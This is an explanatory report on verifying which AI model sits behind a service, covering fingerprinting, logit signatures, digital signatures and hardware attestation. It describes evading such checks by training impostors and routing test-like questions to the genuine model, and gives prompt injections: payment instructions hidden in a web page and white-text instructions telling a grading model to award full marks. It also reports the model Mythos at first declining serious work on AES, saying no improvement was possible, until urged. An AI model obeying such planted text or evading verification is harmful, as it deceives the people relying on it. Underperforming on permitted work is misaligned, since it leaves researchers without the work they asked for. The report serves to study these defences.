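When an agent claims to be a well-known model, a verifier with access to a trusted copy can put the same questions to both and compare the answers. The trusted copy's answers provide the link to the past that identity needs, but this link is weaker than a password because nobody chose the answers to be hard to imitate. Researchers use the term "fingerprint" for a pattern in outputs that reveals which model produced them.

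### Why a model's own name for itself is weak evidence

The simplest check is to ask a model what it is, but a model can't inspect its own weights, so its answer depends on the text it learned from and any standing instructions its operator has added. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) found that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek called itself ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations. When Tian added instructions like those a reseller might use, every substitute model claimed to be the model it was replacing.

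The right name is therefore almost no evidence of a model's identity, since a line of instructions can make an impostor give it. A name that contradicts the seller's claim is somewhat better evidence, because a dishonest seller would not want the model to give it. But DeepSeek's 64% shows that a genuine model may also give the wrong name.

A company can also change a model without changing its name. In April 2025 OpenAI made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, then withdrew the change within four days, all under the same name. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) studied a code that OpenAI returns with its answers to mark the configuration behind them, using 69,600 observations across six model names over two months. They concluded that no name, even one with a fixed date in it, was stable enough to tie a safety test to one system.

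### Comparing answers with a reference

Fingerprinting relies on how a model answers questions about other things. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. The verifier puts a set of questions to a trusted copy of the named model, many times over, and records how often each answer comes up.
2. The verifier puts the same questions to the claimant.
3. A formula measures how far apart the two sets of answers are.
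4. The verifier rejects the claim if the distance is above a threshold, set so that an honest claimant would rarely fail.

Trivial questions work well because language models are bad at choosing at random. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked models to name a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, Claude Sonnet 5 concentrated on 47 and Llama 3.3 on 53, while GPT-4o spread its answers over 42, 37 and 57.

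Suppose a trusted copy of some model answers 47 eight times out of ten and 42 twice, while the claimant answers 47 three times and 42 seven times. To find out how often luck alone would produce a gap of five, the verifier shuffles all 20 answers together and deals them into two groups of ten, many times over. If both sets came from the same model, the real division should look like one of these random ones. About 7% of random deals give a gap of five or more, so a verifier who rejects only when this figure is below 5% must accept the claim. If each side gives 20 answers in the same proportions, so that 47 appears 16 times on one side and 6 on the other, only about 0.4% of deals give so large a gap, and the verifier rejects the claim.

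Statisticians call this a two-sample test. The verifier chooses the 5% rate at which the test wrongly rejects honest claimants. The rate at which it wrongly accepts impostors depends on how alike the two models are and how many answers the verifier collects. A rejection shows only that the answers differ, not what produced them. To name a likely substitute, the verifier needs to compare the answers with profiles of many models and see which fits best.

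### What auditors have found on sale

In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin applied a two-sample test to longer passages of text. They audited 31 commercial endpoints (the network addresses to which customers send questions) that offered Meta's Llama models. At 11 of them, the answers did not match those produced by the weights Meta had published, as Bruckner recounts.

That does not mean 11 sellers were cheating. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), by Cai, Shi, Zhao and Song, found that the test could report a large distance between honest copies of the same model running on different software. The test could also miss real changes. When a small model's weights were stored at lower precision, which makes it cheaper to run, the test usually had a detection rate of about 5%, no better than its false alarm rate. Cai and colleagues favour hardware attestation instead.

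Buyers who go through unofficial resellers seem to fare worse. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined "shadow APIs", services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the developers don't offer them. They found that 187 academic papers had used 17 such services between them. They then tested eight models at each of three popular services, 24 endpoints in all. They used LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that sends chosen questions and finds the closest match among known models. At 11 endpoints (46%), the closest match was a different model from the one on sale. At three more it was the right model, but the match was unusually weak.

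| Kind of mismatch | Example | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Small, freely downloadable model in place of a larger one | GLM-4-9B sold as GPT-5 | 4 |
| Another version from the same family | Gemini 2.5 Flash sold as Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3 |
| Ordinary model in place of one that reasons at length | DeepSeek-Chat sold as DeepSeek-Reasoner | 2 |
| Larger model in place of a smaller one | GPT-5 sold as GPT-5-mini | 2 |

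To measure their tools' error rates, the researchers set up six endpoints of their own, three that served the model they claimed to and three that served a substitute. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of genuine cases and missed 5% of substitutions, while Gao's test wrongly flagged about 5% and missed 19%. At those rates, chance would explain fewer than one of the 11 failures.

These endpoints probably differed from what the sellers advertised, but LLMmap may have misidentified the substitutes. It sometimes named a larger model than the customer ordered, and it's hard to see why a seller cutting costs would supply one. Where GPT-5 appeared to have been replaced by GLM-4-9B, scores on a mathematics competition fell by only 2 to 8 percentage points, much less than they should with such a small model.

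Passing the fingerprint test did not guarantee good performance either. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the genuine model's fingerprint, yet they answered about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% through Google. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the genuine model but reduced its reasoning to save money.

### How few questions are enough

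Bruckner's method asks a model for one-word answers to ten tasks, such as naming a random number, a colour or a city, in each of four languages, making 40 combinations. Tests on 165 models gave an equal error rate of 7.3%, meaning that the threshold can be set so that the test rejects 7.3% of true claims and accepts 7.3% of false ones. With eight combinations, or about 120 questions, the rate was 10.6%. Collecting all the data cost $34.44, or about 21 cents per model.

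By the odds rule, passing a test with a 7.3% error rate multiplies the odds that a claim is true by about 13. If nine endpoints in ten are honest, an endpoint that fails still has about a 41% chance of being honest, so a failure warrants further checking.

These error rates come from comparing two halves of the same collection of answers. A real verifier may have to compare answers from different hosting companies, which is harder. Given one true claim and one false one, Bruckner's distance is smaller for the true one about 97% of the time when both sets of answers come from the same collection, and 88% when the reference comes from another host.

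*Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) identifies models by their answers to everyday questions such as "Name a smell" and "Name a poet". Most models give the same few answers, but a model that says "petrichor" where the others say "lavender" will probably say it again. Parikh calculated how likely each of 94 models was to give the answers received, and chose the most likely one. With forty one-word answers, this method identified the exact model 92.5% of the time, compared with about 1% for guessing. It also identified all ten models tested at a second hosting company under code names that hid which was which. Accuracy fell by 6 to 16 percentage points when the models had standing instructions that the reference models lacked.

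Parikh then spent $7.20 checking 96 endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many hosting companies. All but four matched the model they advertised. The failure rate was much lower than among the shadow APIs, but Parikh was testing openly published models, which any host can download, through a marketplace that names its suppliers. Neither figure is an estimate for the whole market.

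In the clearest of the four mismatches, an endpoint sold as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick gave answers that matched Google's Gemma 4. Maverick ranked 91st of the 94 candidates as a match. The endpoint also identified itself as Gemma 4 in two of three replies, and the billed lengths of three test messages matched Gemma 4's counts exactly. The host replied that it was serving Meta's official release and did not address the billing. Within a week the endpoint was gone from the marketplace. In the second case, the endpoint appeared to be serving the right model with its reasoning switched off. The other two mismatches remain unexplained, including one on the developer's own service.

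### When the seller tries to pass the test

In all these audits, the sellers may not have tried to imitate the model they named. In *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) trained small models to pass as larger ones from the same family. The ranges below show how often each test accepted a model as the larger one, across three pairs of models.

| Test | Small model, untrained | Small model, trained to pass | Genuine larger model |
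|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 4–12% | 76–95% | 81–92% |
| Classifier for ordinary chat answers | 7–29% | 59–71% | 77–99% |
| *Model Equality Testing* | 7–43% | 23–60% | 97–100% |

In one pair, LLMmap accepted the impostor 95% of the time and the genuine model 92% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then about 1, so a pass is no evidence that the model is genuine. The training barely changed the small models' other abilities. One impostor scored 38% on a general knowledge test, against 59% for the model it imitated, so a customer would still have been getting the weaker model.

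The impostors' makers knew which test the verifier would use and what kind of questions it would ask, which made imitation easier. Imitating a model from a different family was also harder, and LLMmap accepted those impostors at most 6% of the time. Zhang, Li and Wang prove, in a simplified setting, that a small model with light retraining can't match a larger one on every input, but an impostor only has to match on the inputs the verifier tries.

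Bruckner argues that an impostor that could match a model's answers to any everyday question would more or less have to be running that model. This is plausible, but Bruckner did not test it, and Zhang, Li and Wang did not try to beat Bruckner's questions.

A seller can also hide a substitute without training it. Tian studied a reseller that lets the genuine model answer the first four turns of a conversation and then switches to a cheaper one. Most of the savings come from the later turns, because the customer's program resends the whole conversation with every turn. In Tian's eight-turn conversations, the switch cut the bill by 52 to 61%.

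A model that takes over partway through a conversation picks up the style of the earlier turns, which is why Tian calls fingerprints contagious. When DeepSeek's model took over from Claude Sonnet, a classifier trained to recognise each model's writing identified DeepSeek's model 72% of the time, down from 97% when it had written the whole conversation. For Claude Haiku, a cheaper model from the same developer as Sonnet, detection fell from 87% to 54%. Rewriting the earlier turns in a third model's style made the substitute's writing more like that third model's, which is good evidence that the style of the earlier turns is the cause.

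Questions about random numbers still exposed every substitute after the handover, but a long conversation also changes the genuine model's answers. Google's Gemma gave 3 as its random digit 94% of the time in a fresh conversation, and 7 most of the time after a long one. A verifier who had collected reference answers in fresh conversations would have mistaken the genuine Gemma for a substitute every time, and the genuine Sonnet 28% of the time. Such questions are also easy to spot. A simple program recognised 98% of test questions of several common kinds, so a dishonest seller could send those to the genuine model and everything else to the cheap one.

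Tian's remedy is for the verifier to send the genuine model the whole conversation so far, four times at each turn. The verifier then ranks the suspect reply and the four new ones by how typical each is of that model. A genuine reply is equally likely to come anywhere in the ranking, so it has a one in five chance of coming last, and a one in 625 chance of coming last four turns in a row. In trials with Claude Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, a test that combined the ranks over four turns wrongly rejected 5.6% of genuine sessions and caught 81% of substitutes. It cost up to about 45 cents a session.

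The remedy requires official access to the genuine model at about the same time as the test. When the reference answers were two to four days old, the test rejected 3 of 24 honest Sonnet sessions. A seller who knows how the verifier ranks replies can also generate several and send the most typical one. Choosing from eight replies lowered detection from 90% to 78% in trials on smaller models.

### The claim of a forgery-resistant signature

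*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) tries to identify a model from the scores it calculates before producing each word. The model scores every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, which often contains about 100,000 tokens. In nearly all current models, one of the last steps scales an internal list of numbers to a fixed length, which places it on the surface of a sphere in thousands of dimensions. The final step stretches and rotates that sphere into an ellipse. The stretching differs from model to model, so each model's scores lie on its own ellipse.

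A verifier who knows a model's ellipse can check whether a set of scores lies on it. In tests on four openly published models, the scores were always closest to the ellipse of the model that produced them, by several orders of magnitude. The method also distinguished a finished model from a version saved shortly before the end of its training. The verifier needs only one set of scores and does not need to know the question or the rest of the model.

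The verifier needs the scores, or probabilities calculated from them, but most companies return only text. At the time of the paper, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that gave access to them, and it did so indirectly and for only a handful of models. The verifier also needs the ellipse, which has to stay secret because anyone who knows it can calculate new points on it. The scheme is therefore more like a shared password than a digital signature. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta suggest that a trusted third party could hold the ellipses and settle disputes about which model produced a harmful answer.

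A forger who doesn't know the ellipse would have to work it out from examples of the model's scores. It takes five points to determine an ellipse in two dimensions, and about *d*(*d* + 3)/2 in *d* dimensions. For a model with 70 billion parameters, where *d* is 8,192, the forger would need more than 33 million sets of scores. At OpenAI's prices in September 2025, collecting enough sets would have cost about $1,000 for its smallest model, $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and over $16 million for a 70-billion-parameter model priced like GPT-4 Turbo.

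The forger would then have to fit the ellipse. The time this takes grows with the sixth power of *d*, so doubling *d* multiplies it by 64. For the 70-billion-parameter model, Finlayson and colleagues estimate thousands of years on 64 processors. They warn that this estimate is rough, since they timed the calculation in at most 256 dimensions and extrapolated from there.

These costs are high, but they assume the best methods now known, and they grow far more slowly than the cost of breaking ordinary cryptography. The scheme is also vulnerable to replay, because each set of scores carries its own signature, and someone could save genuine sets and string them together into a text the model never wrote. A missing signature proves little, because any change to the weights or the scores removes it.

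A follow-up paper, *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026), makes a stronger claim from less information, using only the order in which a model ranks its tokens. A model can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible orders. Even in a toy case with seven tokens and three internal dimensions, only 352 of the 5,040 orders can occur. After one more training step, a small model could no longer produce any of the full rankings the researchers had collected from it.

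They prove that building a second model with the same set of possible rankings is NP-hard, which means that no known method can solve every case quickly. The word "unforgeable" in the title refers to this result. The proof covers the worst case, and nobody knows how hard a typical case is. It also concerns copying the whole signature, whereas an impostor in a conversation would only need to produce single outputs that pass. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues say that the difficulty of forging single outputs is an open question for both signatures.

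Either signature identifies the weights and not whoever is running them, so a fraudster's copy of a published model carries the genuine one.

### If the claimant is more capable than the model it names

A more capable model that does not try to disguise itself can still be recognised. In controlled trials by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, LLMmap missed only about 6% of substitutions when the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash. Stronger models may also be less likely to pick up another model's style by accident. Tian found that when Claude Sonnet and GPT-6.1 Sol took over conversations that smaller models had begun, they drifted towards the earlier style much less than small models did.

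Neither of those models was trying to deceive anyone. Zhang, Li and Wang trained only weaker models to pass as stronger ones, and their largest target had just 14 billion parameters. Their proof that imitation must fail somewhere assumes the impostor has less capacity than its target, so it doesn't apply to an impostor with more. A strong agent posing as a small customer-service model might pass far more thorough tests than their impostors did, but their experiments can't show how hard that would be.

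Greater ability would help with only part of the task of forging the ellipse signature. A forger would still need a minimum number of examples, because with fewer, and no other knowledge of the weights, many different ellipses fit the data and even a very capable forger couldn't tell which is right. A company could therefore protect its signature by limiting how many scores it gives out. The thousands of years of computing are a less secure barrier, because a claimant might find a faster method.

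A claimant with access to the genuine model could also forward it any question that looks like a test and return its answer. Tian's simple program showed that recognising the usual test questions takes little ability.

Every method here also needs earlier answers to compare against, and none exist for a kind of agent that nobody has met before. Parikh's method always picks the best match from its list of 94 known models, so it would misidentify such an agent as one of them.

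## Do digital signatures hold against a claimant that can find new mathematics?

Unlike a model's fingerprint, a digital signature is designed to be hard to copy, so against ordinary impostors a valid signature is much better evidence of identity than any pattern in an agent's answers. But a claimant that could find new mathematics might forge signatures without stealing a key. The strength of the evidence against such a claimant depends on what cryptographers promise about signatures.

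### Checking a signature by challenge and response

Suppose a customer has registered a public key with a bank, and someone now contacts the bank as that customer to make a payment.

1. The bank picks a random number it has never used before and sends it to the claimant, together with the bank's own name and the details of the payment.
2. The claimant's software calculates a hash of all this, combines the hash with the private key, and returns the result, which is the signature.
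3. The bank calculates the same hash and uses the public key it has on file to check that the signature fits.
4. The bank crosses the random number off, so that the same signature can't work twice.

Because the challenge includes the bank's name, the customer's software can refuse to sign it if the customer is dealing with a different business. This makes it harder to relay the challenge to the real customer, as the criminals did with the diner and the jeweller.

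RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes, has the shortest arithmetic. In a toy version, the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. If the hash is 5, the customer raises 5 to the power 7 and divides by 33. The remainder, 14, is the signature. The bank raises 14 to the power 3, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 5, which matches the hash.

A forger who doesn't know the private key, 7, could try every number up to 33 until one passed the check. A real key uses a number with more than 600 digits instead of 33, so that search would take far too long. But anyone who knows that 33 is 3 × 11 can calculate the private key from the public one. The number in a real key is also the product of two primes, and no published method can find them in a feasible time on an ordinary computer.

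### What the security promise depends on

Cryptographers define forgery as a game. The attacker receives the public key and may ask the key's owner to sign as many messages as it likes. It wins if it then produces a valid signature on any message the owner hasn't signed, even a meaningless one. Designers usually claim that, if a certain mathematical problem is hard, no attacker with feasible computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning. Where they can prove this, they do so by showing that any method of winning the game could be used to solve the problem.

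Digital signatures are secure only against attackers with limited computing power, because a public key determines its private key. An attacker with unlimited time could find the private key by trying every possibility, so only the lack of a faster method protects the owner.

Digital signatures are secure only if the mathematical problem behind them is hard to solve, and nobody has proved that for any scheme in wide use. The evidence is that able people have tried to solve these problems for years and failed. When cryptographers estimate that breaking a key takes 2^128 steps, they mean with the best attack they know of. Someone with a better attack needs fewer steps, and if they tell nobody, the official estimate stays the same.

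Human mathematicians' failure to solve a problem is good evidence that it is hard for humans, but much weaker evidence that it is hard for a mind far better at mathematics. Mathematicians already know a method that would break most signatures now in use. It requires a large quantum computer, a machine that uses quantum effects to speed up certain calculations, and no one has built one large enough. Post-quantum cryptography is meant to withstand attacks from both quantum and ordinary computers.

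A forged signature passes the same check as a genuine one, so a valid signature doesn't help a bank tell its customer from an impostor who can forge one.

### The attacks on HAWK and AES

*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) reports that an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, found new attacks on two well-studied designs. One was HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering as a post-quantum standard and that had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Mythos found a faster way to recover the private key. For the smallest version of HAWK, this reduced the estimated number of steps from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. At a billion steps a second, the attack would take less than five minutes instead of about 585 years.

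The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The researcher who supervised it had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on project management.

Nobody had deployed HAWK, and its larger keys remain impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would restore the lost security but remove much of HAWK's appeal as a compact scheme. Other candidates have had worse flaws; SIKE, from an earlier NIST competition, could be broken in an hour on a laptop. Cryptographers hold these competitions to find such flaws before anyone relies on the schemes. The flaw in HAWK took less time and specialist knowledge to find than earlier ones did.

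Mythos also improved an attack on AES, the cipher that protects most stored and transmitted data. AES encrypts data under a shared key and doesn't produce signatures. Cryptographers often study weakened versions of it, in this case one cut from ten rounds of scrambling to seven. Mythos made the best attack of its kind on that version 200 to 800 times faster. The attack still requires the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choice, so nobody can carry it out, and the full cipher is unaffected.

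The HAWK attack was much easier to check than the AES attack. Anyone can test it by making a new key pair, running the program on the public key, and seeing whether it recovers the private key. The AES attack needs far too much computation to run, so people had to follow the reasoning. Mythos found that attack in about a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was right. They weren't cryptographers, and specialists might have been quicker.

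A claimant can therefore prove that it can break a scheme by breaking it, if the attack is practical. As with other tests of ability, a failure proves much less, and the claimant may not have tried hard. At first Mythos wouldn't work seriously on AES, saying that nobody could improve on the existing attacks. It made progress only after a researcher urged it to look for new ideas. So a report that a model found no weakness is hard to interpret without knowing how much effort went into the search.

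Anthropic adds that a year earlier, language models could not break even the most basic ciphers. At that rate of change, a scheme's resistance to this year's models is weak evidence that it will resist next year's.

### The lattice papers of November 2026

HAWK was only a candidate, but on 30 November 2026, Anthropic published results on two finished NIST standards, ML-DSA for signatures and ML-KEM for agreeing on encryption keys. Both rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. To save space and time, the standards use lattices with extra algebraic structure.

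Anthropic had shown the results two weeks earlier to members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside cryptographers. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the most prominent result is a new quantum attack on certain structured lattices. Doubling the size of the problem roughly squares the amount of computation an exponential attack needs. The computation needed for the new attack grows much more slowly.

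At the sizes people use, however, the new attack is far less efficient than the old ones, which are already far from practical. It would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Its advantage also appears only as each structured part of the lattice grows, but the standards fix the size of those parts and add more of them to increase security.

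Other results in the same collection support cryptography based on lattices without the extra structure, and Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. CIRG thinks people should expect the quantum attack to improve soon, and that the important question is whether any improvement will make the real standards easier to break. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic described itself as "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics behind those standards over the long run.

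In a footnote, CIRG mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis was that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles grows exponentially in the worst case. Researchers had built many other results on it. The attacks run on ordinary computers and take only slightly less than exponential time, but they show that even a widely trusted assumption about how hard a problem is can be false.

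### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed on 5 December

The lattice papers are public, so anyone can judge them, but a second discovery has not been made public. On 2 December, US officials said that AI companies had told them about weaknesses in some cryptography now in use. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI.

| Question | The companies' answer |
|---|---|
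| Who found the weaknesses? | Researchers at each company, separately, while testing unreleased models |
| Where are they? | In the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet, where they have always existed |
| Which algorithms have them? | Withheld |
| How did the researchers find them? | Withheld |
| When? | "In recent months"; exact dates withheld |
| How serious are they? | No immediate threat to the public; no further detail |
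| Do they affect NIST's post-quantum standards? | No |
| Are they connected with the lattice papers? | No |

The companies also don't say whether the weaknesses affect signatures, encryption or both. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research …*, neither they nor the government has said whether the discoveries break the affected standards or only weaken the assumptions behind them.

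The US government had briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The centre's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use, but that it posed no immediate threat (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

The companies have good reasons for secrecy, since details could help attackers before anyone has replaced the affected algorithms. But secrecy also prevents the public from checking the discovery, whereas a sceptic could check the HAWK claim by running the program. In December, a bank that wanted to know whether its customers' signatures were still safe had to rely on statements from two companies and two governments, and none of them would say which signatures to worry about.

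The companies' reassurance is also limited to what they know. They write that laboratories outside America do research too, and somebody else could have found the weaknesses earlier and said nothing, since the weaknesses have always existed.

### Replacing older signatures

The US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the White House's cyber director responded to the recent advances in a joint statement. They judged that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to the affected cryptography, but told industry and government to move to post-quantum cryptography faster.

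In separate advice to operators of classified and military systems, NSA recommends listing everywhere a system relies on public-key algorithms or signatures, then replacing the riskiest first. It emphasizes firmware, the built-in software that starts a device. A device typically checks the manufacturer's signature on each firmware update using a public key the manufacturer installed. If attackers learn to forge that signature, they can sign their own updates, and the owner may have to replace the hardware.

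*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the accompanying guidance lists older algorithms to remove without saying that anyone has broken them. The list is therefore not a reliable guide to what the two companies found.

NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it had assessed the research Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, notes that NIST's statement seems to refer only to the published lattice work. It was the companies that gave the assurance that the undisclosed weaknesses don't affect those standards. NIST also wants organisations to speed up their transition, starting with high-risk and critical systems, and plans to retire older algorithms sooner.

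The US government had already set deadlines for replacing cryptography that quantum computers could break. According to Ars Technica's *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto* (2026), an order issued in June requires the most important federal systems to adopt post-quantum key agreement by the end of 2030 and post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031.

Putting signatures second, after encryption, makes some sense. An eavesdropper can store encrypted messages today and read them once someone finds a way to break the encryption, but nobody can go back and forge the answer to a challenge that a bank sent last year. A thirty-year contract signed in 2026 is still at risk, though, because someone who learns to forge signatures in 2040 could produce a different contract with the same date, and a court would need other evidence to tell which was genuine.

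The new schemes also rest on unproved assumptions, so CIRG recommends designing systems that can switch algorithms quickly. It also encourages hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics. For example, a bank could accept a payment only if it carried two valid signatures of different kinds. The second signature adds little if the same impostors can fake both, and a claimant that is very good at mathematics in general is more likely than others to have broken both schemes.

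Another way to reduce the risk is to use signatures that rely on fewer mathematical assumptions. NSA's list of approved algorithms, which Stern (2026) presented in March, includes ML-DSA for general signatures but LMS or XMSS for software and firmware. LMS and XMSS rely only on a hash function, so unlike ML-DSA, they would not be affected by a discovery about lattices, though someone who could defeat the hash function could still forge signatures. They are less convenient because the signer has to reliably track which one-time keys it has already used.

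Organisations also need to switch to a new signature scheme before the old one fails. While the old scheme is still secure, a bank customer can use it to sign a new public key, and the bank can update its records online. Once somebody can forge the customer's old signature, they can register their own key in the customer's name. The bank then needs another way to confirm the customer's identity, such as a visit in person.

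### Authentication without a hard problem

If the bank and the customer have already shared a secret, they can authenticate messages without relying on any unproved assumption. The computer scientists Mark Wegman and Larry Carter described how in 1981. The sender attaches a short number, called a tag, that depends on both the message and the secret. A common later version uses polynomials, much like the test with the 40 switches:

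1. The bank and the customer choose a large prime number *p*. They meet in private and share two random numbers, *r* and *s*, each between 0 and *p* − 1.
2. To send a message, the customer splits it into an agreed number of blocks and turns each block into a number smaller than *p*. Call these *m*₁, *m*₂ and so on up to *m*ₙ.
3. The customer calculates the tag and sends it with the message:

tag = *m*₁*r* + *m*₂*r*² + … + *m*ₙ*r*ⁿ + *s*, keeping only the remainder after dividing by *p*

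4. The bank does the same calculation and accepts the message if the tags match.

Suppose *p* is 101, *r* is 7, *s* is 20, and the message is 5, 12, 3. The sum is 35 + 588 + 1,029 + 20 = 1,672, and the tag is the remainder after dividing by 101, which is 56. A forger who wants to change the 12 to a 13 has to add *r*², or 49, to the tag and take the remainder again, which gives 4, but the forger doesn't know *r*.

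The forger can't work out *r* from the message and its tag either. For each of the 101 possible values of *r*, exactly one value of *s* produces a tag of 56. A forger with unlimited computing power could list all 101 pairs, but nothing in the message or the tag makes one pair more likely than another. Unlike a public key, which determines its private key, this tag doesn't determine *r*, so no new mathematics can extract it.

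The general bound follows from a fact about polynomials. Suppose the forger has seen one message with its tag *t*, and sends a different message, *m*′, of the same length with the tag *t*′. The bank accepts the forgery only if

(*m*′₁ − *m*₁)*r* + … + (*m*′ₙ − *m*ₙ)*r*ⁿ = *t*′ − *t*, again comparing remainders after dividing by *p*

The *s* cancels out. At least one block is different, so this is a nontrivial polynomial equation in *r* of degree at most *n*, and at most *n* values of *r* satisfy it. Since *r* is equally likely to be any of *p* values, the forger's chance of success is at most *n*/*p*.

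For a message of 1,000 blocks (7,000 characters, at seven to a block) and the prime 2^61 − 1, which is about 2.3 × 10^18, a forger's chance of success on one attempt is at most 1,000 / (2.3 × 10^18), or about 4 in 10^16. A million attempts would give the forger less than one chance in two billion, and a sensible bank would stop accepting messages long before that many failures.

This guarantee requires the two sides to share a secret in advance and use it only once. If the customer tags two different messages with the same *r* and *s*, an eavesdropper can learn a great deal about the secret. Wegman and Carter showed that the two sides can keep the same *r* as long as each message gets a fresh *s*. With the prime above, a million messages would use about 7.6 megabytes of random numbers, which a customer could carry home from the bank on a memory stick.

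The numbers must also be truly random, and they must reach both sides safely. If a program generates them from a short password, or the bank sends them over the internet with ordinary encryption, the guarantee again depends on a mathematical problem being hard to solve.

One-time tags can't replace signatures everywhere. Anyone with the public key can check a signature, but only someone who holds the secret can check a tag. A bank that shares a secret with a customer could have made the tag itself, so the tag can't prove to a court that the customer sent the message. Each pair of parties also needs its own secret, so a thousand companies that all deal with each other would need 499,500 secrets. Tags suit a bank and its existing customers much better than agents that meet for the first time on the internet.

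### Stolen keys, deceived signers and false enrolment

Even a scheme that nobody could ever break would show only that somebody used a certain key on a certain message.

A thief who copies a signing key can sign as its owner, and a bank that checks the signature will see nothing wrong. A one-time secret kept on a memory stick is just as easy to misuse once someone has copied the stick. Keeping a key inside a chip that never releases it makes copying harder, but someone who takes over the machine may still be able to make the chip sign messages.

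The owner of a key may also sign something they would have refused with better information. If Fideuram had required the chief executive's signature on every confidential request, the impostors' WhatsApp message would have failed, because they didn't have his key. But the bank's payment orders really did come from Fideuram, from people who had been deceived. Other banks could have checked Fideuram's signature on every order and still sent the money abroad. Similarly, an AI agent that follows payment instructions hidden in a web page signs the payment with its own valid key. Even a signed delegation from its principal may not stop the payment if it falls within the agent's limits.

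False enrolment happens earlier, when the bank first connects a name with a key. Suppose an impostor opens an account with a forged passport, or appears on a video call with a cloned face and voice, and registers a public key as the customer's. From then on, the impostor can pass every challenge without forging a signature, using a private key that nobody else holds. If the real customer later turns up with a different key, the bank's records will make the customer look like the impostor.

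## What can hardware attestation prove about the system at the other end?

A signature shows that somebody used a certain key, but not what program was running when they did. A bank that receives a signed message from a company's machine can't tell whether the approved assistant sent it or some other software with access to the same key. Remote attestation is meant to identify the software. The processor holds its own signing key, which the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to extract, and uses it to sign a record of the software it has loaded.

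### How a chip reports its software

The software runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor isolated from the rest of the machine. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory so that the operating system and the machine's administrators can't read it. Intel and AMD sell server processors with this feature. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, note that the major cloud companies also offer TEEs that work with graphics processors (GPUs), which makes it practical to run large models inside them.

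Attestation then takes four steps:

1. As the TEE starts, the chip calculates a hash of the code it loads. This hash is called the measurement. If the model's weights arrive later, the measured code can hash them too and add the result to what the chip will sign.
2. The verifier sends a fresh random value.
3. The chip signs the measurement and the random value together.
4. The verifier checks the signature through a chain of certificates that ends with the manufacturer, confirms that the random value is the one it sent, and compares the measurement with a known-good one.

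In outline, the chip's report is:

report = Sign(hash of code and weights, random value), using the chip's secret key

The random value prevents replay, as in any challenge-response protocol. The known-good measurement, usually called the reference, is a hash that the verifier calculated from published files or obtained from someone it trusts.

The verifier also needs to link the report to the answer it receives. Otherwise a claimant could fetch a genuine report from an approved machine and answer from a different one. One solution is for the measured code to include a hash of the question and answer in the data the chip signs.

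### A grant application scored by a hidden model

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes attestation for public agencies that use a language model to help score research proposals. These agencies keep the model and the scoring rules secret so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to them. But a rejected applicant may want evidence that the agency used the model and rules it had declared.

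Suppose an applicant receives a score of 62 and appeals. An independent auditor has the hashes of the approved model, scoring rules and prompt. The agency gives the auditor a signed, timestamped record that contains those same measurements, a hash of the submitted file, a hash of the cleaned-up text the model read, and the output. If every check passes and the hardware is sound, the auditor has learned that:

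- a genuine chip from a known manufacturer signed the record;
- the TEE had loaded the approved model, rules and prompt;
- the model read the text whose hash is in the record, which the auditor can compare with the applicant's own file;
- the score was 62 when it left the TEE.

The auditor hasn't learned whether 62 was a fair score. Bicakci writes that attestation "does not certify that the model made a good decision". For instance, an applicant might use white text on a white page to hide an instruction to award full marks. Bicakci's system checks for such tricks before the model reads the proposal, but if it missed one and the model followed the instruction, the record would still be valid.

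The auditor also can't tell from the record how the model will score the next proposal. The measurement is a hash of the model's weights, and nobody can work out from a hash how the model will behave. A model that behaved well in tests and badly in service would have the same measurement both times.

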